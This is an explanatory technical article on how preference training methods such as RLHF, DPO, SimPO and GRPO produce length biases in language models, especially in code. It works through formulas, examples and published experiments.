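# Length and simplicity biases in preference-based training of language models for code

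## How preference training works and what "shorter" and "simpler" mean for code

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including source code. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it further in a second phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

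A known side effect of preference training is that models give longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists reports of this going back to 2020. Part of the explanation may be length bias, a preference for longer outputs even when quality is equal. Most of the evidence concerns prose. But language models now also write a large share of new software, where extra length adds work because somebody has to read, test and maintain every line. Whether preference training lengthens the programs themselves is a separate question from whether it lengthens the chat around them.

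### Two programs and one choice

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The developer samples two answers from the model, which means letting it generate twice with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Version A does all the work in a single line, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
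    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

Version B goes step by step:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    """Return the unique items, in order of first appearance."""
    if items is None:
        return []
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Given the list 3, 1, 3, 2, both versions return 3, 1, 2. Version A works because a Python dictionary cannot hold the same key twice and keeps its keys in the order they were added. Version B keeps a set of the items already processed and copies an item to the result only the first time it appears. The text in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers that does not affect the result.

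The one difference in behaviour between A and B is how they handle `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. B returns an empty list, while A stops with an error.

A rater then chooses between the two outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes the usual rating scales. Some developers use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but even those ratings were reduced to a record of which output won. Such records are called preference data. If B wins, the record doesn't include the reason, which could be the docstring, the handling of `None`, the visible loop or just an impression of thoroughness. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong.

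### From choices to a score

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A,

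P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model currently scores version A at 0.4 and version B at 1.2, the difference is −0.8, and sigmoid(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 31 per cent, against 69 per cent for B. Fitting lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked B, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater picked A, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and the adjustment is larger. Over many pairs, the scores settle where the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

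Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction. Scores of 10.4 and 11.2 would give the same 31 per cent, so a reward is not an absolute grade of code quality. The formula also does not include raters' reasons for their choices. If raters pick programs like B in 69 per cent of such pairs, the best fit is a gap of 0.8, and the reward model can produce that gap from any feature that tends to separate preferred programs from rejected ones, such as careful handling of missing values or the number of tokens.

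The last step trains the language model itself. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from scores, changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In practice developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

average r − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

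KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for the kinds of answers it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty limits drift toward longer answers but does not rule it out. The next section gives the theory of exactly how the amount of drift depends on β.

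### DPO, and training on tests

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to train without a separate reward model. For any reward, the best solution to the penalised objective above is known. It is the starting model's probability for each answer multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and the starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore puts the language model's own probabilities into the formula and trains on the preference pairs directly, without sampling new answers. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the winner B and halved that of the loser A, the implied reward gap is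 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), about 0.14. The implied chance that B wins is still only 53 per cent, so training continues to widen the gap. Because DPO uses the same kind of preference pairs as before, it can also pick up any regularity in them, including length.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which call the function on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 if the program gives the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. His example is a four-line function for the Fibonacci numbers that calls itself twice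 and earns the full reward by passing three tests, the largest of them for the tenth number. The tests don't include the fiftieth number, which would take the same function tens of billions of calls to compute.

On a test suite made of ordinary lists, the two duplicate-removing functions, A and B, both earn a reward of 1. If the suite also includes a test that expects an empty list for `None`, A's reward drops to 0. The docstring, variable names and nine additional lines in B don't affect the reward in either case. Unless one style passes more often, the reward doesn't favor any style among passing programs, so the style of the final code depends on the starting model and any other rewards the developer adds.

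Training for code nevertheless relies mostly on tests. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which presents reward models for code, reports that post-training for code generation has largely avoided such models and used rewards from running the program. Tests need no rater, and Lambert observes that training against them is much less prone to exploit flaws in the score than training against a learned reward. But tests need self-contained code that runs, which *Themis* describes as very rare in natural code. They also usually measure only functional correctness, which leaves out readability and maintainability, one of the five criteria in the *Themis* preference data. This gap has become more visible as models have improved, because tests that nearly every model passes no longer separate better code from worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, notes that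 by September 2026 the leading system solved 97 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited set of real repository tasks.

Some training for code still uses human preferences as well as tests, though. OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, as trained with reinforcement learning to run tests until they pass and to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues review before accepting it). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes reward models fitted to programmers' choices as a way to cover readability, clarity and idiomatic style, which test rewards miss. Many models go through both kinds of training. Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe Lambert describes, learned from about a million preference pairs before a short run on verifiable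 rewards, and DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, was trained on both together in its final stage. This makes it hard to tell from a released model's code alone whether a habit in it came from preference data.

### Three lengths

The length of a coding model's reply can be divided into explanation length (the prose around the code), code length (the size of the program), and reasoning length (the working the model writes before it answers). Studies of "response length" often add some of these together.

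A model can write wordy prose and overly terse code at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, ran into this while tuning its instructions for GPT-5. The model's messages were too wordy, with status updates and summaries that interrupted the user, but its code was too terse to read easily, with mostly single-letter variable names. Cursor set the model's verbosity parameter to low and added a written instruction to use high verbosity for code. This is one customer's experience, reported without measurements. The guide also separates the verbosity parameter, which controls the length of the final answer, from reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.5 keeps the two settings separate.

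A finding about explanation length does not transfer to code length, because the two can be scored differently. A rater in a chat interface compares whole replies. If one reply contains version A followed by three paragraphs on how dictionaries keep their order, and another contains only version B, the first reply is longer but has the shorter program. A rater who simply preferred longer replies would then reward concise code by accident. A unit test runs only the program, so the three paragraphs would not affect its result. Singhal and colleagues ran experiments on web question answering, dialogue and technical questions from StackExchange, and counted the tokens in entire answers. Even for the technical questions, where an answer may include code, such a count cannot show whether the code or the explanation grew.

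Reasoning length needs separate treatment for another reason. Lambert writes that in early RLHF, answers grew longer for marginal gains in preference rankings. Models trained with verifiable rewards also tend to write more, but the extra tokens mostly help solve the task, and their number rises along with performance. Longer reasoning may therefore be useful computation, and does not by itself show that anyone preferred length. It might still lead to longer code, for example if a model considers twenty special cases and then writes code for all of them. As of October 2026, Kadam knew of no study that had directly measured whether verbose reasoning yields verbose code.

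### Short, simple, readable, elegant

People who ask for "simpler code" may want any of several things, and the two functions help to pull them apart.

Code length can be measured in lines, characters or tokens. Version A is shorter than version B by all three, with two lines to B's eleven.

A program is simpler when its structure has fewer cases and moving parts. Version A has no branches of its own, whereas B has a loop, two conditions and two collections to keep consistent. A is therefore also simpler, partly because Python's built-in dictionary handles the bookkeeping internally. But shorter code is not always simpler; deleting B's docstring, for example, shortens it without changing its structure. Kadam cites a comparison in which models tended to write code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions.

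Whether code is readable depends on the reader. A programmer who knows the dictionary idiom understands version A at a glance. A programmer who doesn't know it may wonder why the code uses a dictionary, and could easily miss that the items stay in order, because the line doesn't indicate this. That second programmer can follow version B from top to bottom, and its docstring states that the code preserves order. Cursor's complaint about single-letter names also concerns readability, since longer names add characters but make the code easier to follow.

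Elegant is the least settled of the four. It usually means that the means fit the purpose with nothing wasted, and it is partly a matter of taste. Some Python programmers would call A elegant. Others might object that it builds a dictionary only to throw the values away. A sharper case is a well-known way of compressing B's loop into one expression:

```python
[x for x in items if not (x in seen or seen.add(x))]
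```

If `seen` starts as an empty set, this expression gives the same result as the loop. Adding an item to a set returns `None`, which Python treats as false, so the condition can add each new item to `seen` while testing it. The expression is short, but it performs the same checks as the loop and is harder to read than either of the other versions.

Concise code here means code with few redundant lines for what it does. B is longer than A partly because its two lines for `None` change what the function does. Depending on the program around them, those lines may prevent a crash or hide a mistake in the code that supplied the missing list. A rater may pick B for that protection, for the docstring, or just because they like the look of a longer answer, and a single choice between the two functions doesn't show which. A fairer test of length bias would remove the guard from B so that both versions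 behave alike. It would also have to account for the docstring, which some readers consider part of the code's quality.

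## Theory: how a small preference for length becomes much longer output

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, and they pick the longer answer 60 per cent of the time when it is one standard deviation longer. (If lengths follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.) This preference is mild, but with an ordinary setting of the KL penalty, the best-scoring model trained on those choices writes answers that are on average four standard deviations longer.

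### From 60 per cent to 98 per cent

Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average length, and suppose the reward depends on nothing else, so that r = w × z. For a pair one standard deviation apart, the Bradley-Terry formula requires sigmoid(w) = 0.6, which gives

w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

The fitted reward model therefore adds 0.405 for each standard deviation of length. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent rater errors average out as data accumulate, but a systematic bias can persist and enter the reward model.

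Training then sets this reward against the KL penalty. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p(y), and the trained model gives it q(y), then

KL = sum over all answers of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y)).

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero when they give the same probabilities. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one of them a standard deviation longer, and the starting model picks each half the time. The KL is 0.02 if training raises the longer answer's probability to 60 per cent, and about 0.6 if training raises it to 98 per cent. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the larger change adds a penalty of 0.06 and raises average reward by about 0.2, while the smaller change adds almost no penalty but raises average reward by only 0.04. A model that chose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, as the raters did, would therefore miss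 most of the available score.

The model that maximises the penalised objective is q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, the formula behind DPO, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any trained model, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between that model and q. Since β ln Z is fixed, the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the model equals q.

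In the two-answer case, the formula multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and the model produces the longer answer 98.3 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, and the model produces the longer answer 60 per cent of the time. This matches the raters' preference only because the starting model was evenly split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training with a KL penalty does not generally reproduce the reward model's preference probabilities, and that in extreme cases the minority preference disappears.

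### Four standard deviations

A real model can write answers of many lengths. If the starting lengths follow a normal curve, the probability of z is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Multiplying by e^(wz/β) and completing the square gives a constant times e^(−(z − w/β)²/2). That is the same curve with the same width, but its centre has moved from 0 to w/β. For a model whose answers start with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the 60 per cent preference has these effects:

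| β | Shift in standard deviations | New average length in tokens | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 220 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 241 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 403 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 605 | 32.9 |

At β = 0.1, the starting model exceeded the new average length about once in 39,000 answers. Even a 52 per cent preference, which a small survey of raters would probably miss, shifts the average by 0.8 standard deviations at the same β.

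*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for several features at once. The average values of the features shift by Σc/β, where c lists the reward's weight on each feature and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Length can therefore grow even if raters don't care about it. If raters reward answers that cover more special cases, and such answers tend to be longer, length rises along with coverage. *Reward Bias Substitution* also points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of setting β = 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards.

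The normal curve simplifies the arithmetic but isn't essential. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the change in the average of any bounded trait equals its covariance with e^(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the result also applies to length within a fixed limit. When the penalty is strong, the change is roughly the trait's covariance with the reward, divided by β. If the starting model always wrote answers of the same length, the covariance would be zero and this kind of training could not lengthen them.

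Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest, amplifies a preference for length differently. If the reward depends only on length, keeping the best of 16 answers increases length by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, whether raters preferred the longer answer 60 per cent of the time or 52. Selection uses only the ranking, so the limit on added length depends on n, not on the strength of the preference.

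### What limits the shift in practice

Four standard deviations is the optimum of a simplified objective. Real training usually stops before reaching it, and can fall well short, partly because the model can only learn from answers it samples, and at first it almost never samples one that long. Developers also cap the number of tokens in an answer. In one of their three settings, Singhal and colleagues found that answers already near the cap had little room to grow.

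The reward is unlikely to stay linear in length either. Raters who like a third paragraph may dislike a tenth, and padding may lower other parts of the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that many developers also adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target. If length is normally distributed, shifting its mean by m standard deviations produces a KL of m²/2, so a target of 2 allows a shift of at most two standard deviations, however strongly raters favour length.

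Lengths also depart from a normal distribution in ways that make the problem worse. They cannot be negative, and their distribution often has a long right tail. If that tail falls off exponentially, more slowly than the tail of a normal curve, the formula has no finite solution at β = 0.1. The factor e^(wz/β) then grows faster than the probability of long answers shrinks, and only the token cap limits the length. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues more generally that a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve.

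### Length in DPO

DPO aims at the same optimum, so the same amplification applies. Its implied reward, β × ln(q(y)/p(y)), also depends on length, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 a 100-token answer gains 0.1 in implied reward and a 400-token answer gains 0.4. When the preferred answers are usually longer, a small uniform increase like this can lower the loss without teaching the model what made those answers better.

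*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), was the first study of this problem in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human choices between assistant replies and between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for the replies and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

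The summaries allow a rough check on the size of the effect. A gap of 2.7 tokens is about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a weight w of about 0.2 if the two lengths in a pair vary independently. At β = 0.1 the predicted shift is two standard deviations, or 27 tokens, which would lengthen a 37-token summary to 64. The prediction agrees fairly well with the result, but the implied reward did not put a constant weight on length. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, whereas length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote. Most of the length bias therefore appeared when the implied reward was extrapolated beyond the preference data.

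Their remedy charges a price α for each token. Writing L(y) for the length of answer y, the objective becomes

average of (r(y) − α × L(y)) − β × KL,

and the best policy is q(y) = p(y) × e^((r(y) − αL(y))/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p(y)) + α × L(y) + β ln Z.

When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z term cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. For a winner W and a loser V,

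P(W beats V) = sigmoid(β ln(q(W)/p(W)) − β ln(q(V)/p(V)) + α(L(W) − L(V))).

The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose α is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer. Before training, the log-ratios are zero, and the formula gives the winner a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, compared with 50 per cent under ordinary DPO. The update is smaller than in ordinary DPO because the length term already explains part of the preference. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the chance starts at 27 per cent and the update is larger. In the 200-token example above, the weight on length was 0.405 per 50 tokens, so an α of 0.0081 would cancel it exactly.

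Regularised models trained with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher, by close to 20 per cent on the dialogue data and 15 per cent on the summaries. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers, but that bias can't explain a gain at matched length. In one longer run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The regularised model kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. These 2024 results come from one small model and two prose datasets.

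### Dividing by length: SimPO

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) averages log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. It defines the implied reward as (β / L(y)) × ln q(y), which needs no starting model, and requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin.

Suppose both answers have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. The total is −50 for a 100-token loser and −200 for a 400-token winner. If training compared totals, it would have to raise the winner's average above −0.125 to put it ahead, which means raising the typical probability per token from about 61 per cent to 88 per cent. This pressure inflates the probability of long text. If training compared averages instead, the two answers would start level, and a small improvement would put the winner ahead.

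Without the division by length, the SimPO model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. DPO's correlation was between these, at 0.59, because dividing by the starting model's probability cancels part of the effect. But DPO's answers were no longer than SimPO's, so this correlation does not reliably predict how much a model writes. The same experiments tested the method of Park and colleagues on four larger models. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on three of them and lowered it on the fourth. The largest gain was 2.3 points.

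Length normalization does not always help. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding it to another variant of DPO clearly lowered scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper's explanation is that training then maximises the average reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward. However, Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so it may favour longer answers. Dividing by length also leaves the preference data unchanged, so if raters choose answers with extra examples and headings, a model trained with SimPO can still learn to add them.

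### GRPO: a length bias without preference data

Answers can also grow longer in training without raters. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method often used with verifiable rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same question, checks each one, and gives it an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Positive advantages make answers more likely and negative ones make them less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the usual formula introduces a length bias because it divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length.

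In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400, each token carries a penalty of 1/100 in the first and 1/400 in the second. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Each token of a short right answer likewise gets a larger upward update than each token of a long one, so the bias favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

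Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with no KL penalty. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divide by length even though PPO's formula doesn't.

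Later work supports parts of this account. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers under GRPO tended to be longer than right ones, but this could also be because hard problems require more reasoning and produce more mistakes.

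The bias may be small in practice, however, and it doesn't always lengthen answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single GRPO step, so the bias has little effect there. GSPO, a related method, has a safeguard against large updates that discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. When they trained the same model under otherwise identical settings, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. After they added harder mathematics problems, answers grew longer with GSPO too.

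Changing the divisor creates other problems. The DAPO method divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a 400-token answer counts four times as much as a 100-token one. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that the balance between rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones then depends on which are longer. It also criticises the per-answer average for giving every answer the same total weight regardless of length.

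### Where the extra tokens go

Preference training, with a reward model or with DPO, affects the length of whatever the rater saw. For a coding question in a chat, that is usually the explanation and the program together. SimPO divides by the length of that reply. GRPO divides by the length of everything the model writes, which was nearly all reasoning in the mathematics experiments.

Even if raters value every extra token equally, the explanation and the program can grow by different amounts. In the formula of Lamparth and colleagues, parts of a reply whose lengths vary independently grow in proportion to the variance of their length, the square of the standard deviation. If explanations have a standard deviation of 60 tokens and programs one of 10, then with the 60 per cent preference and β = 0.1, the explanation gains about 240 tokens and the program about 7. The numbers are invented,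 but a coding model's explanations could plausibly become much longer while its programs barely change. If program length varied more than explanation length, most of the growth would be in the code. If raters liked long explanations but disliked long programs, the code could shrink while the whole reply grew.

The GRPO bias also doesn't depend on where the extra tokens are. A failed attempt with 300 extra tokens of reasoning gets the same reduced penalty per token as one with 300 extra tokens of code. Among attempts that pass their tests, the bias favours shorter ones. So none of these mechanisms shows by itself that the program gets longer. Kadam observes that no one had directly studied how the RLHF or GRPO mechanism affects code quality.

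### When the longer answer should win

The calculation so far assumes that the two answers are equally good. Often the longer one is better because it contains more of what the user asked for. Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative, and Lamparth and colleagues treat length as contributing directly to quality by making an answer more comprehensive.

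Suppose the user who wanted duplicates removed had also asked for a docstring and for an empty list when the input is `None`. Version B, the step-by-step function, does both, and the one-line version A does neither, so a rater should pick B and a reward model should score it higher. If B is 60 tokens longer, a length penalty with an α of 0.01 per token lowers its reward by 0.6 relative to A. B then keeps its lead only if the requested parts add more than 0.6 to its reward.

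Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem in prose. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

In the example, extra length is worth rewarding only until the code meets the request. Once version B has its docstring and its check for `None`, another twenty lines guarding against inputs that can never occur add nothing the user wanted, but a reward that includes a fixed bonus per token would still increase.

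## Training experiments: how preference data changes answer length

Since 2020, researchers have measured how much longer answers get when a model trains on real preference data, and have tried several ways to stop the growth. Only two of the datasets, a collection of StackExchange answers and HelpSteer3-Preference, cover programming in any depth. HelpSteer3-Preference includes choices made by people with software engineering experience.

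### Summaries with a length budget

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in 24 to 48 tokens. The models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references because labellers preferred longer ones.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices to separate length from quality. It predicts the winner from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for two summaries of equal length. For example, a hypothetical model that wins 75 per cent of comparisons has log-odds of 1.10. If the regression attributes 0.40 of that to length, the model's length-controlled win rate is 67 per cent. In the real data, this adjustment reduced but did not eliminate the preference for the trained model's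 summaries, and the model still beat the supervised baseline at every length.

The next year, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) dealt with length in the instructions to labellers instead. Labellers were asked to imagine that each summary had a token budget equal to its actual length, such as 100 tokens for one and 200 for the other, and to pick the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. The task and the permitted lengths had also changed, so the instruction may not fully explain this result. Neither study involved code.

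### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues ran the first thorough test of how much RLHF depends on length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, where upvotes determine which answer counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

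| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the shares in the third row by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, about half of the gain came from something other than length. The cap on answer length explains part of this difference, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may also depend more on other features.

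The last row comes from a run that replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks when an answer has exactly L tokens. For WebGPT, L was 156, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5. This reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the answers, and such judges may themselves favour longer ones.

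Judge bias can't fully explain these results, though. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model for each WebGPT question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons, while the model trained on the length-only reward won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. When they removed the KL penalty from that training, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 per cent. They hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with description instead.

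### Attempts to stop the growth

The same team tried four changes to the reinforcement learning step: tripling the weight of the KL penalty, penalizing length, discarding overlong answers, and rescaling the rewards. Every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. Several runs with a length penalty or cutoff failed to raise the reward at all. The effect on quality varied. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges were almost evenly split between the rescaled model and ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it cut the average from 94 to 82, and the rescaled model won only 41 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

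These results pointed to the reward model as the main source of the problem. The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would have been right for 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlations between reward and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. On most training pairs, the reward models never became confident either way. Where they did, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even on pairs where the shorter one was labelled as better.

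Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data by dropping pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length barely changed. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 70 to 62 per cent. The language model trained on the balanced Stack data wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, and beat ordinary PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons.

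The technical dataset was the one whose preferences could train a model to give shorter answers and perform better, though the code in those answers was not necessarily shorter.

Another change to the data added pairs in which the preferred answer addresses the question and the rejected answer addresses an unrelated one. Length does not reliably indicate which answer in such a pair is preferred. With these pairs added, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. The models trained with these rewards improved less consistently. On Stack, their answers stayed at 256 tokens but won 58 per cent of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO, while on RLCD their answers grew to 112 tokens and won 44 per cent.

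### Software engineers chose longer replies

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 human comparisons of replies from 17 language models to real users' prompts. Three to five people judged each pair. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) prompts, work experience in software engineering for the code prompts, and fluency in the language for the multilingual prompts. Those who judged the general prompts had no such requirement.

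The guidelines told annotators that length should usually not affect their ranking directly, and that if they considered two replies tied they should slightly prefer the shorter one. The preferred replies were still longer in every group, and the gap was largest for code:

| Group | Preferred reply (characters) | Rejected reply (characters) | Difference | Accuracy when style favours the right answer | Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer |
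|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The last two columns show how each reward model, trained on one group's choices, scored on RM-Bench. This test pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies their length and formatting, such as headings and lists. The reward model trained only on code choices did best of the four when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but it scored close to chance when the wrong answer was. RM-Bench also covers chat, mathematics and safety, so these scores don't measure how the reward model treats programs specifically.

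The preferred code replies were 371 characters longer on average. Wang and colleagues counted programs and explanations together, and replies in this group usually contain both, so the extra characters could be in either. Outside the code blocks, preferred replies had more list items (5.8 against 4.4) and more bold text, so at least the explanations were more elaborate. The programs may have been longer too, since the guidelines asked code annotators to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style. Some of the shorter replies may also have been incomplete or wrong. Code annotators used words connected with correctness in 55 per cent of their written reasons.

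Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests that includes coding, the starting model averaged 3,790 characters per reply. The English reward model, which combined the general, STEM and code choices, raised the average to 13,133. The multilingual one lowered it slightly, to 3,607, and an older one, built from an earlier HelpSteer dataset, raised it to 4,154. The pattern was the same on two other benchmarks, where the English reward model more than tripled reply length. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music, the model trained on the English rewards also gave an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers.

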